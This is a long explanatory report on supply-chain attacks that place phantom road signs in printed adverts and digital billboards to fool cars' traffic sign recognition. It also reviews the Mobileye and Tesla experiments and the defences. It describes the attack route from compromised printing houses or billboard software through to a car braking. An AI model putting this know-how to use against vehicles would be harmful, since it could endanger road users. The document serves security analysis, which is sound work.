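# Supply-chain attacks on autonomous driving perception: phantom road signs in print and on billboards, and the defences against them

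## How a car reads a road sign and what a phantom sign is

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the function in a car that finds and classifies road signs in camera images. It is one of the car's driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which warn the driver or control part of the driving. A phantom sign is a printed, displayed or projected flat image that a car's perception system misidentifies as a real road sign. Anyone with a projector could make one at the roadside, but a supply-chain attacker does not have to be there, because they alter a product before it reaches the place where it does harm. In this case, the attacker breaks into a printing house's computers or a billboard's content system and adds a phantom sign to an advertisement, which the advertiser's contractors then put up next to the road.

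Sign-reading cameras are now common in cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of such cameras for at least 13. In the European Union, new cars must have intelligent speed assist (ISA). According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, ISA works out the current limit from a camera, satellite navigation, map data or a combination of these, shows it, and alerts the driver when it changes.

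### From camera frame to brakes

The camera sits behind the windscreen and captures a stream of still frames. The process can fail at this stage if the sensor or the sign is covered, and *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (Menon, 2026) lists both as common causes of failure. An object detector, a model trained to locate and label objects in an image, then processes the frames. For each candidate object it produces a box, a label and a confidence score, and the software drops candidates that score below some threshold.

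Wang and colleagues divide current detectors into two families. One-stage detectors such as YOLO locate and label objects in a single pass, which makes them fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN pick out promising regions before labelling them, which is slower but more accurate. Carmakers generally keep their systems closed, so researchers get much of their knowledge about detectors from public models and can only infer that it applies to cars.

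After the car finds a round sign with a red rim, it still has to identify the number inside. It does this by classification, which picks a label from a fixed list, and that list can be out of date. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?* quotes Hana Stolařová, who runs development of sign reading at the parts supplier Valeo, on a case from Sweden. The authorities there had redrawn the running children on a warning sign so slightly that a driver would hardly have noticed, but the camera classified the new children as roadworks until engineers loaded the new design.

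A single frame is weak evidence because a distant sign covers only a few pixels and a passing lorry can block it a moment later. Systems therefore combine detections over time. Ordinary object tracking typically holds a result for less than three seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. Many commercial sign readers instead keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position, a design Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation.

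The car then compares the camera's reading with the speed limit stored in its map. When the two differ, the carmaker decides which one the system should trust more, Stolařová told Auto.cz. Most cars do not update their maps online, so the map may be out of date, but a car that prefers the camera will also accept the camera's mistakes. This step may therefore reject a phantom sign in one brand of car and accept it in another.

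The remaining sign readings go to the driver, to the car's controls, or to both. Euro NCAP, the European body that gives new cars their safety ratings, has separate sections for speed limit information and speed control in its test protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2025). Kia's *How does traffic sign recognition (TSR) work?* explains that the sign reading feeds other assistance functions, which can adjust the cruising speed when the limit changes. Stop signs can lead to a stronger response. A Model S with the feature described in Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* detects the sign using its forward cameras and GPS data, shows a notification on the instrument cluster, and slows to a stop.

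### What the automation level decides

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. For phantom signs, all that matters on this scale is whether the car acts on its reading of a sign and whether a person is watching who can overrule it.

At level 0 the system only warns the driver. An example is the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit with a camera under the rear-view mirror and a small display in front of the driver. A false sign puts a wrong number on the display, which causes harm only if the driver believes it. At level 1 the car handles either speed or steering, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. In a February 2026 filing to the Californian regulator, Tesla described its most advanced consumer system, FSD (Supervised), as level 2, requiring a licensed driver at the wheel, monitoring at all times (DSHR's Blog, 2026). The supervising driver can cancel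 a false stop, but only after the car has begun to brake. At level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, and at levels 4 and 5 the car needs no driver.

A car's automation level is a rough guide to what a false sign reading can do, and the functions that receive the reading are a better one. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) expect false notifications below level 2, and dangerous actions such as sudden braking or swerving from level 2 upwards. But adaptive cruise control on its own counts as level 1, and it changes the car's speed. Auto.cz notes that a wrongly read limit affects it too, and Autocar reports a warning from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, that implausible limits could cause harsh braking or acceleration in cars that have it. In the same car, the same false reading may only display a wrong number while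 cruise control is off, but change the car's speed once the driver turns it on.

The evidence on driverless cars is mostly anecdotal. CarExpert's *How a T-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* describes how Jason Carr, an Arizona man, stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. A Waymo robotaxi came to a complete stop and drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Some commenters objected that the car had stopped for a pedestrian. The runs in which he hid the shirt count against that explanation, but one man's street test is weak evidence for any general claim about driverless cars.

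### Three kinds of phantom

Security researchers divide attacks on sign recognition into hiding attacks, which make the system miss a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that is not there. In the work that Wang and colleagues survey, hiding attacks usually use stickers on a real sign, and appearing attacks usually use a poster the size of a whole sign. The supply-chain attacks on advertising are appearing attacks because an advertisement on a bus does not touch the real signs along the route.

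Nassi and colleagues define a phantom as a two-dimensional representation of an object, used to deceive a driver-assistance system. Their definition covers pictures of cars and obstacles as well as signs. The intention to deceive matters to a court, but the detector's output is the same for a planted stop sign and for one that a designer innocently used as decoration. How the image comes to pass for a sign does matter, and this can happen in three quite different ways.

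The simplest phantom sign is an unaltered picture of a real sign, placed where no sign belongs. People recognise it as well as the machine does. If the picture shows a stop sign, the detector's "stop sign" label is correct in a narrow sense. The system's only error is failing to register that the sign is part of a picture.

An innocent element can also resemble a sign without copying one. A number in a circle looks similar to a speed limit sign, and Nassi and colleagues used the winning numbers in a lottery advertisement this way, while people looking at the advertisement see lottery numbers. Stickers showing a speed on the backs of lorries and buses are a borderline case, because they look almost like copies of a sign but have a legitimate meaning of their own.

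An adversarial pattern is an image optimised so that a model misreads it while people see something else, which need not resemble a sign. The attacker exploits features that one particular model responds to. The model in the car is usually secret, so the attacker optimises the pattern on a public substitute and hopes it also works on the car's model.

These differences determine which defences might work. A proofreader at the printing house could spot a stop sign in a hamburger advertisement, but would have no reason to question a lottery number and might mistake an adversarial pattern for an ugly background. A depth sensor should respond to all three in the same way, because they are all flat.

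### Why a detector accepts a picture

Training is the most plausible reason a detector accepts phantom signs. Engineers show a model many labelled pictures of real signs and adjust it until its error rate is low enough. The model learns to match features of those signs, such as their geometry, edges, outline and colours. The training pictures do not include signs on billboards labelled "fake", so training never penalises the model for accepting one. A good phantom has the features of a real sign, so the detector responds to it in the same way.

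Drivers learn to recognise signs too, but they also know what an advertisement is and that the authorities don't post speed limits on the side of a bus. Training a detector on pictures of genuine signs doesn't teach it any of this. If the test pictures come from the same kind of collection as the training pictures, the detector can score very well without being able to tell a fake sign from a genuine one.

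The same thing happens with objects other than signs, as one would expect if the fault lies in the training method. Nassi and colleagues show a public detector labelling a picture of a person on a bus advertisement as a real person. The training method seems nearly sufficient to explain the errors with plain copies and lookalikes.

[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "For plain copies and lookalikes this explanation is close to sufficient."]

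To explain adversarial patterns, we must also assume that a model learns some features that people do not use or even notice. For commercial cars, the whole account remains an inference because outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

Suppliers work around the problem. Stolařová told Auto.cz that her team tries to read mainly the signs on the right of the road, to avoid picking up advertisements or signs that vandals have turned round. But this can miss the sign for the end of a built-up area, which often stands on the left in Germany and elsewhere.

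### Misreadings without an attacker

Tesla released its stop sign feature as a beta in April 2020, and soon afterwards an owner posted a video of his car slowing for a roadside Burger King sign. Nassi and colleagues write that the car slowed to a stop, and Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* also speaks of cars slowing down and stopping. But Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021), which describes the video itself, says the car begins to slow on a 40 mph road, then carries on. This milder version is probably right for that drive. Tesla fixed the fault in a software update, and Burger King built an advertising campaign around the incident.

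Business Insider reported that a Tesla on a highway repeatedly mistook a low, unusually yellow moon for a yellow traffic light. The moon is neither flat nor a sign, so it is not a phantom sign in the strict sense. But the error shows how a system can misidentify an object when it matches colour and shape without checking distance.

The same article describes a less famous but more relevant case. In April 2021 an owner noticed that his car always came to a full stop at the same spot in the middle of a road. The car was reacting to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. This plain copy of a sign produced the reaction an attacker would want, although there was no attack. Business Insider adds that it is arguably safer for a car to recognise too many stop signs than too few. Designers who share that view will tolerate some phantoms in order to miss fewer real signs.

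These cases are old by the standards of the industry, and the software has improved. Early sign readers often picked up the speed stickers on lorries and buses, and Auto.cz reports that this has mostly stopped. But on a demonstration drive through Prague with Stolařová and her colleagues, who build the system, it read 100 from a sticker on a bus at a stop in a built-up area. The engineers could not explain the error on the spot. Stolařová spent some time at her laptop, and the error did not recur on a second drive. This is a single event, but it happened in ordinary traffic. heise online's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* also reports that cars sometimes pick up a symbol on a lorry's tarpaulin.

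European approval requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) to identify the correct speed limit for 90 per cent of the distance driven. Thatcham Research measured this and also how often the system was right when the limit changed. Hyde (2026), in *Speed limit warning fail*, and others reported the results in June 2026. The MG ZS was right for 91.3 per cent of the distance and at 74.3 per cent of the changes, while the BMW i5 was right for 98.39 per cent of the distance and at 90.3 per cent of the changes. According to Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů*, the Tesla Model Y was nearly perfect by distance but wrong at 17 per cent of the changes.

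Those figures include missed signs, so they do not show how often the cars displayed phantoms. The Tesla's main problems were variable LED signs and poor map data outside towns. The more relevant errors are speed limits that do not legally exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which all three cars displayed at times. A 5 might come from a sign on private land and a 100 from a misread digit, but the totals do not distinguish between such causes. The cars' plausibility checks, if they have any, did not keep these values off the display.

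### The route of an attack

A deliberate phantom sign starts as a change to the artwork, which is then displayed on a bus or a billboard. A passing car detects the phantom as a real sign and reacts, perhaps by registering the wrong speed limit or braking hard. Different people control these stages. The printing house or advertising agency holds the artwork, an operator runs the billboard, and the carmaker and its suppliers decide what the car detects and how it responds. Securing the artwork protects every car, but only against phantoms that come through that printing house or billboard network. A check inside the car can work against phantoms from any source if it can tell them from genuine signs, but it protects only that car.

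## False signs printed into advertisements

The printed version of the attack comes from *bAdvertisement*, a 2022 paper by Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. Some of them had earlier inserted a stop sign into the image on a digital billboard, and they expected billboard companies to tighten their security in response. They looked for another way an attacker could get a false sign onto the road and chose printing houses, which they consider an easier target. Their experiments test only the last step, in which a car's camera views a finished print. The paper supports the earlier steps only by argument, so they need separate checking.

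### From the printing house to the road

In this threat model, the attacker gains control of one computer on the printing house's network and alters an advertisement file before an otherwise normal print run. The attacker has nothing more to do after that, and need not be near the bus or billboard when a passing car reacts to the phantom sign.

This distance reduces the attacker's control. The advertiser decides which buses carry the advertisement, and each bus travels through streets with different speed limits. A phantom 30 km/h sign could slow cars on a faster road but would have no effect in a 30 km/h zone. The attacker also can't switch a printed sign off or show it only to chosen cars. The method might therefore suit someone who wants disruption and doesn't mind whom it affects, but it would be a poor way to attack a particular person.

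Nassi and colleagues list what an attacker might want and which phantom could bring it about:

| Attacker's aim | Car's reaction | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Sudden braking | Stop sign, no-entry sign, or an obstacle such as a car |
| Reckless or illegal driving | Driving fast | Speed limit sign |
| Traffic jam | Slowing down or stopping | Speed limit sign or no-entry sign |
| Sending traffic onto particular roads | Avoiding certain roads | No-entry sign |

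These are predictions. The printed phantoms in their experiments were all speed limits, and the device they used cannot slow or stop a car.

Some of the other entries look doubtful. Nassi and colleagues concede that a phantom person on a bus makes little difference, because a car that correctly detects the bus already has the same reason to slow down. The same presumably applies to a phantom car. An obstacle pictured on a roadside billboard is outside the car's path, so it should matter only if the system also misjudges its position.

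In some cars, a single phantom no-entry sign on the back of a bus could put the symbol on the display but would not set off the warning. According to Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)*, a manual page for the company's sign reader, the no-entry warning sounds only when the system recognises more than one no-entry sign at once and the car passes between them. A no-entry sign can divert traffic only if the driver, or a car that chooses its own route, treats it as real.

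### What the Mobileye 630 PRO accepts as a sign

The test device was the Mobileye 630 PRO, the add-on camera and display from the level 0 example above. Before printing anything, the researchers needed to know what it would recognise as a sign, which *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) had already measured in some detail. Three of the four *bAdvertisement* authors also worked on that paper, so the 2022 tests are a follow-up by largely the same people on the same model of device, not independent confirmation.

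Both papers use the same basic set-up. A projector 2.5 metres from a white screen projected a picture of a sign onto it, while the researchers drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device straight towards the screen at about 25 km/h. Projection let them change the sign between runs without printing a new one.

The device recognised signs even when their colours were wrong. In 2022 it first recognised three signs in their true colours, then others in colours that no authority uses. In 2019 it had also accepted a speed limit sign in plain black and white. A public detector based on Faster R-CNN likewise labelled a grey sign on a grey background as genuine. There may be a sensible reason for this tolerance, since real signs fade and street lighting changes their colour, and a recogniser that required the exact red would miss some of them. However, a designer's choice of colours therefore gives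 no protection.

*MobilBye* tested a speed limit in seven wrong shapes: a triangle, a rectangle, a pentagon, a hexagon, a star, an arrow and a random polygon. The device detected none of them. This narrows the range of advertisements that could pass for a speed limit sign, because a number in a box or on a star-shaped price label should have no effect, at least on this device.

Another *MobilBye* experiment shows that the 630 PRO does not go by shape alone, although both papers conclude that it does. The researchers projected 21 speed limit signs with unusual numbers. The device displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It displayed 5 correctly. The other 15 numbers, including 27, 43, 150 and 200, produced nothing, even though they were in the right kind of sign. The system therefore ignored most of the incorrect signs, although Nassi and colleagues conclude that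 it does not ignore them.

These results would fit a recogniser that compares each number with a fixed list of known limits, picks the closest, and returns no limit if none is close enough. It is hard to tell from outside why 69 would be close enough to 60 when 43 is not close enough to 40. An attacker therefore can't predict the device's response to an unusual number from the number alone. The conversions are a little worrying for a defender, because once the device has read 180 as 110, any later check for impossible limits receives an ordinary value.

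The same researchers found that the device missed signs less than 16 cm across. It detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away, over five repeats with signs of different sizes. It also detected projections lasting 100 milliseconds but missed shorter ones, probably because the camera records too few frames per second.

The minimum size and viewing time are not much of an obstacle for print. The back of a bus has plenty of room for a 16 cm circle, and a car following the bus may have the picture in front of it for minutes. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres in a second, so even a roadside picture that the camera can read only from 16 metres would be in range for about a second, ten times the 100 milliseconds the device needed. The minimum viewing time matters much more on a digital billboard, where an attacker can make a sign appear and vanish.

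The *MobilBye* results on time of day don't apply to printed signs. *MobilBye* reports 20 drives for every hour of the day, in which the attack worked at all hours but best in the evening and at night, as one would expect of a projected image, which is harder to see in sunlight. A printed sign is easiest to see by day and needs headlights or street lamps after dark.

The 2022 paper also tests whether the device takes account of what surrounds a sign. The researchers projected signs onto the leaves of a tree instead of a screen, and the device read them as real. They conclude that it ignores context. The test does show that the device can read a sign on a ragged, uneven surface, but it is weak evidence about context because real signs often stand in front of trees. A stronger test would put the sign somewhere no real sign could be, such as the middle of an advertisement on a moving vehicle,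 as the lottery experiment did.

In another *MobilBye* experiment, the researchers hung the projector from a drone and showed a false sign to the Renault as it drove through a town. The display changed to 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 30, so the device did not rule out a limit three times the real one, even in the middle of a town. The team reported its findings to Mobileye and Tesla and was waiting for replies when it wrote the paper.

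### The lottery advertisement

For the print experiment, Nassi and colleagues chose a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers looked much like speed limit signs. The 630 PRO recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35, so they changed the middle number from 35 to 30. They printed the advertisement, fixed it to the back of a car to imitate a bus, and followed it around a closed car park in the Renault. The display showed a 30 km/h limit.

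They also report a second scenario, in which an attacker tries to make cars go faster. Here the display showed 50, which was already one of the winning numbers in the original advertisement, so the advertisement was a phantom sign even without alteration.

The paper's most interesting result is that an ordinary designer triggered a false reading by accident. This is good evidence that the weakness exists outside contrived pictures, but it also makes the printing house less important. If an advertisement can put a false limit on the display without an attacker, the attack adds only a choice of number, and the demonstration doesn't make clear how much choice the attacker has. The altered advertisement contained both a 30 and a 50. Nassi and colleagues attribute each reading to the matching number, but they don't explain why the device picked out one in the first scenario and the other in the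 second. An attacker who wanted to slow traffic to 30 might get 50 instead.

The reliability of the effect is unknown. For the lottery advertisement, the paper gives only the two readings and a video of each, without the number of trials or failures. This shows that the misreading can happen, but not whether it happens on nearly every approach or on one in twenty. Causing a traffic jam would require a rate closer to the former. The conditions also favoured the attack, with one car directly behind the other and no public traffic around them. One advertisement, picked for its resemblance to speed limit signs, is not enough to estimate how many others could carry a phantom.

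Nassi and colleagues' claims about consequences go well beyond their data. They say their results show that such advertisements can cause cars to slow down or speed up, and that a phantom on a bus would make all nearby driver-assistance systems slow their cars, causing congestion. In their experiment, though, a person drove the car, and its speed never depended on the display. The experiment does support the claim in their abstract that the device gave a false notification to slow down.

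This is only partly reassuring, because many newer cars can act on the limit they read. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) awards points to a car if its speed limiter or adaptive cruise control takes its set speed from the recognised limit. The carmaker can choose whether the driver must confirm the change. The car should adopt the new speed, or offer it to the driver, within five seconds. If the new limit is below the car's current speed, the car must begin to slow down or warn the driver within 30 seconds. A false 30 on the back of a bus could therefore slow a car that needs no confirmation, if its recogniser makes the same mistake as the 630 PRO.

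Even then, the speeding-up scenario looks weaker. Euro NCAP expects adaptive cruise control to raise the speed only when traffic allows, and a car that has just read a false limit from the back of a bus is still behind that bus. It could not accelerate until it overtook the bus or the bus turned off, and by then it might have passed a real sign. A roadside advertisement would not block the car in this way.

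### Whether anyone would notice

Nassi and colleagues claim that humans cannot tell the advertisement was altered, but they did not test this on anyone. The claim is plausible for a driver behind the bus, since a 30 among lottery numbers looks no stranger than a 35. But people who know what the advertisement should contain might also look at it.

The client is the obvious person to catch the alteration. Printers commonly send the client a proof, a sample to approve before the full run, but the paper does not discuss this step. A lottery company has an unusually good reason to read the proof closely when the altered number is a winning number, because ticket holders would compare their tickets with the wrong number and some would complain. Using a lottery advertisement helped the researchers make a picture that the camera would detect as a sign, but it also meant the client could easily check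 the numbers against the draw.

The client could catch the wrong number on a proof only if the file had been altered before the proof was made. The threat model places the alteration before printing, which could mean before or after approval. If someone changed the file after approval, the proof would be clean, and somebody would find the error only by comparing the finished prints with the approved version. Proofing therefore offers real but partial protection, and nobody seems to have measured how much. A simple experiment could give people who approve advertisements for a living a set of altered and unaltered proofs and count how many alterations they catch.

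Proofing also can't catch the 50, because the client wanted that number there and it was correct. Proofing checks that the advertisement matches the order, so a reviewer would have to look separately for shapes that a car might misread.

After the advertisement goes up, the best clue would be a pattern of wrong readings near certain buses. Drivers are unlikely to spot it. Thatcham Research found that recent cars often show the wrong limit with no attacker involved, so a driver used to such errors has little reason to blame the bus in front. In Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, says these errors are why people switch the function off. A carmaker that collected readings from many cars would be better placed to see the pattern. An investigator could also examine the advertisement itself, because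 a print, unlike a picture on a screen, stays as it is until somebody takes it down.

### Evidence from newer cars

No one appears to have published a repeat of the lottery experiment on a newer car. The paper was peer reviewed for a workshop of the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in June 2022, and the university's publication record for Nassi and colleagues lists only two Scopus citations. Citation counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that few researchers have followed it up. The available evidence about newer cars comes from other kinds of tests and from carmakers.

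In the most direct academic comparison, Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on commercial sign readers in 2024 and found that an attack that worked on one car model and one type of sign did not generally work on others. A trick that works on a 630 PRO may therefore not work on another manufacturer's camera. But most of the published attacks depend on patterns tuned to the quirks of a particular recogniser, while the lottery number relies on looking like a sign, which every recogniser has to respond to. That might help it work on other cars, but only a test on several cars could settle it.

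Carmakers have warned customers about this weakness for years, in terms that come close to describing an advertisement on a bus. Toyota warns that its system may show the wrong sign when the vehicle ahead has stickers on its rear, or when the system detects something similar to a sign it can recognise. A Honda CR-V manual hosted by ManualsLib says more specifically that the display may show a sign that does not exist when a lorry ahead has a speed limit sticker on its back. Honda's web page *Traffic Sign Recognition System* extends the warning to signboards and structures that resemble a sign in colour or shape.

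The problem is also older than the research. A BMW repair manual, which AutoRepairsHQ offers in a collection for cars up to 2013, states that signs attached to lorries can lead to incorrect recognition, especially when the lorry is stationary or the car is overtaking it or driving behind it. Shah's *Traffic sign recognition explained* describes the same confusion between a fixed speed limit sign and one on the back of a bus.

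These warnings show that manufacturers know of the error and have not ruled it out, but not how often it happens. A manual is partly a legal document, so a company has good reason to list a fault that it has seen only a few times. Most of the warnings also concern stickers that look almost exactly like speed limit signs, which make an attack easier than a lottery number would.

Thatcham's test comes closer to a measurement, though of a related fault. Its three cars displayed illegal limits over a little more than 4,500 miles of driving, whereas the 630 PRO had ignored most unreal limits or turned them into ordinary ones. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the *MobilBye* team knew exactly what was on each sign, while Thatcham's published figures do not identify what each car had misread. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that newer systems no longer have the problem.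 Auto Express suggests that carmakers could update their software to reject limits that a country does not use. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't help with the lottery advertisement, since 30 and 50 km/h are ordinary limits in much of the world.

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol may push carmakers to reduce false speed limit readings. It checks every change on the car's speed limit display and treats the change as valid only if it comes within about two seconds of a real change of limit. A car that picks up a false limit from a lorry or an advertisement in the middle of a 50 zone therefore scores lower for accuracy. The test route covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, so it will probably include some accidental phantoms. But the score doesn't separate phantoms from other errors, so a carmaker could do well overall without fixing this fault.

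### Compromises in the print trade

Nassi and colleagues offer the least evidence for the first step of the attack, breaking into a printing house. They did not attack a printing house or survey how printing houses protect their computers. They argue that a printing house is an easier target than a digital billboard because their earlier work had made people aware of the danger of unsecured billboards. This argument assumes that billboard operators read that work and acted on it, and it doesn't address how well printing houses protect themselves. The claim may well be true, since many printing houses are small businesses that accept files from strangers all day, but nobody has shown it.

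A documented case of malware in the print trade suggests how such a compromise might begin. *Printer company provided infected software downloads for half a year* (2025), by the German security firm G Data, describes what happened after the YouTuber Cameron Coward tried to review a Procolored printer. When he plugged in the USB stick that held the printer's software, his antivirus program raised an alarm. Procolored told him it was a false positive. He asked for help on Reddit, and a G Data analyst checked the software on Procolored's website.

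The analyst found 39 infected files among the downloads for six printer models, most of them last updated in October 2024. The files contained two malicious programs. One was XRed, a backdoor, here meaning a program that gives an outsider access to a computer. It could record keystrokes, take screenshots, delete files and run the outsider's commands. The other, which the analyst named SnipVex, watched the clipboard for Bitcoin addresses and replaced them with the attacker's to divert payments. It also copied itself into other programs, which probably explains why so many files were infected. The attacker's address had received about 9.3 bitcoin in total.

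XRed is the more relevant of the two to the threat model, because someone with that kind of access to the computer that runs a printer could, in principle, reach the artwork waiting to be printed. But XRed's command server had been offline since February 2024, months before the date on most of the files, so the people who downloaded these files were safe from remote control. G Data found no evidence that anyone had planted the malware deliberately. Its analyst thought it far more likely that Procolored had failed to scan its own computers, and noted that an attacker gains nothing from distributing a backdoor that no longer works. Procolored said the infection might have come from the USB drives it used to transfer the software. It took the downloads offline around 8 May 2025 and later supplied clean versions.

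Nothing in G Data's account suggests that anyone altered a customer's artwork. SnipVex did something loosely similar by swapping one string of characters for another, which worked only if the user did not notice, but it targeted Bitcoin addresses, not pictures. HotHardware's *This $7,000 Printer Spread Malware Through Infected Drivers For 6 Months* identifies Coward's machine as a V11 Pro, which prints with ink that hardens under ultraviolet light. A company that prints advertisements for buses and billboards is likely to use much larger equipment from other suppliers, with its own software and perhaps better security.

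The case makes it more believable that an attacker could reach many printing businesses through a supplier they trust, without breaking into each one. Malware reached the computers of people who print for a living or a hobby through the official downloads of a company they had paid, and it stayed available for about half a year. G Data adds that some customers may have dismissed their antivirus warnings because the software came from the manufacturer. But finding the right advertisement at the right printing house, and altering it before the run, would take much more than an infected printer driver.

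## False signs inserted into digital billboards

Unlike a print, a digital billboard lets an attacker choose when a false sign appears and disappears, because software can replace the picture at any moment. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested this version of the attack in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), before the printing-house work. They concentrated on split-second phantoms, which appear too briefly for most drivers to notice. They didn't break into a billboard, so the evidence that outsiders can do so comes from other break-ins.

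### From the advertiser to the screen

An advertiser or its agency makes the advertisement and sends the file to the billboard's operator. The operator loads it into content management software, which schedules what each screen shows. The software passes the file to a player, a small computer in or near the billboard that sends the picture to the display. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2025) describes a typical product, Samsung's MagicINFO, which combines a web-based tool for making content, a server, and a player program on the displays. Operators also use it to update the displays' firmware and diagnose faults remotely.

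Altered content could enter at any of these points. Changing the file at the agency is much like the printing-house attack, and the operator may catch it before scheduling the advertisement. Someone who controls the content software can make the change after that check, on every screen the software serves. Someone who gets into a single player, over the internet or by opening the cabinet, can change one billboard. Some operators pay an outside firm to distribute their content, and an attacker who breaks into that firm can change the screens of several operators at once.

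### The Tesla experiments

To find out how long a phantom has to be visible for the car to detect it, the team projected stop signs onto a white screen two metres in front of a Tesla Model X. They made 24 videos for the projector, which showed 24 frames a second. The sign lasted one frame, about 41 milliseconds (ms), in the first video, two frames in the second, and so on up to a full second. It appeared once in every second of video, starting one frame later each time. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms, or ten frames.

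This design gives the longest signs very few trials, because a sign lasting 11 frames can start at 14 points within a second, while one lasting the whole second can start at only one. If the team played each video once, the perfect score above 416 ms comes from 105 appearances, only one of which lasted a full second. The appearances also came about a second apart, so a car that tracks signs over time may have carried evidence over from one to the next. Such a threshold is still plausible. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* (2021) explains that these systems wait for a minimum time to avoid reacting to dirt on the lens.

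*Demo*, a short 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes the billboard test. They added a stop sign to the upper left corner of nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube. A 42-inch television on a closed campus road stood in for the billboard. A Tesla Model X with HW 3, the company's newest driving computer at the time, drove towards it on Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. The car identified the stop sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

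The paper gives the sign's duration as 500 ms. Nine frames last that long only at 18 frames a second, which is slow for video, so either the duration or the frame count may be wrong. At 24 frames a second, the sign would have lasted 375 ms, slightly less than the duration at which detection became certain in the projector test.

A person looking at the screen can also see a stop sign in half a second, so the attack relies on the driver looking elsewhere or at another part of the picture. According to Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of an October 2020 WIRED article, the team wrote an algorithm that finds the parts of a video where a phantom would be least noticeable.

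In another experiment, the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Model X with the older HW 2.5 computer. The car was travelling at 18 mph on cruise control and braked to 14 mph. The WIRED article says the Tesla stopped for a phantom pedestrian, but Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduces the team's early summary, which gives the drop to 14 mph. The result has little bearing on billboards, because the pedestrian appeared on the road ahead of the car, while billboards stand beside the road.

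### Where the 125 milliseconds come from

In a one-line summary on their project page, also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe a Tesla stopping for a stop sign shown for 125 ms. This conflicts with the 500 ms in their account of the billboard test and is far below the 416 ms threshold.

The shorter time, 125 ms, almost certainly applies to the Mobileye 630 rather than the Tesla. The WIRED article gives 0.42 seconds as the time that reliably fooled the Tesla and an eighth of a second as the time that fooled the Mobileye. Kaspersky's report on a talk the researchers gave in 2021 divides the figures in the same way. The early summary that Paganini reproduces mentions 125 ms for a phantom in an advertisement and for one projected from a drone, but not for any test in which a Tesla braked. The figure is also close to the 100 ms that the *MobilBye* projector tests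 had found for the same Mobileye device.

In the published results, a very brief phantom made the Mobileye display a wrong speed limit, and a phantom of about half a second made the Tesla stop. The Mobileye only displays speed limits, so its result does not show that the shorter phantom can stop a car. Kaspersky calculates that a car at 60 km/h travels about two metres in 125 ms and almost seven in 400 ms.

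### How far the results reach

*Demo* reports one successful stop, but not the number of attempts or a control run with the unaltered advertisement. The researchers say they put the television "in the middle of the road", which could mean halfway along it or in the car's lane. If it was in the lane, the car may have stopped for the television itself rather than the stop sign on it. Their picture of the dashboard shows that the car had registered the sign, so the sign is the likelier cause, but a control run could easily have settled the matter.

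A television on a campus road is also a poor model of a highway billboard, which is usually higher and further to the side, and which cars pass faster. A large highway screen could show a bigger sign, and the team told WIRED that the technique would transfer easily to one. But the experiments did not measure whether a car would still treat the sign as applying to its own lane.

Mobileye executives discussed the earlier drone test with a reporter in 2019. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, they insisted that there was no exploit or vulnerability, because the system had seen a picture of a street sign and accepted it. They added that in semi-autonomous cars other inputs, such as GPS, would limit the effect of bad camera data. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* later printed nearly the same words as a direct quotation from Mobileye to the researchers, but they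 appear to be the Ars Technica reporter's paraphrase.

The first of Tesla's two answers, reported by Threatpost, concerned early tests with projected stop signs. The researchers had run those tests on a car with an experimental stop sign function switched on. Tesla declined to comment on a car with a modified internal configuration, and the researchers left that demonstration out of their paper at the time. The same objection may not apply to the later billboard test, because Tesla's stop sign feature had been available to customers for six months when that result became public.

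In October 2020 Tesla emailed the researchers a broader defence, saying that Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over. Mirsky replied that people don't use it that way. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, Cyber@BGU's repost of an otherwise sceptical Ars Technica article, gives him some support by citing a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on. Even an attentive driver would have trouble with this failure, because the sign that caused it has gone from the screen by the time the car brakes.

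No one appears to have published a billboard test on a current car. Tesla has replaced both the HW 2.5 and the HW 3 computers since these experiments, and its software has changed even more. As with the lottery advertisement, the low success rates that Wang and colleagues measured are only weak evidence here, because the McDonald's test used a plain picture of a stop sign. The 2021 case of a Tesla that kept stopping for a stop sign on a billboard is better evidence that the effect was not limited to a campus road, but it is only one case, and the picture did not flash on and off.

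### Break-ins at real screens

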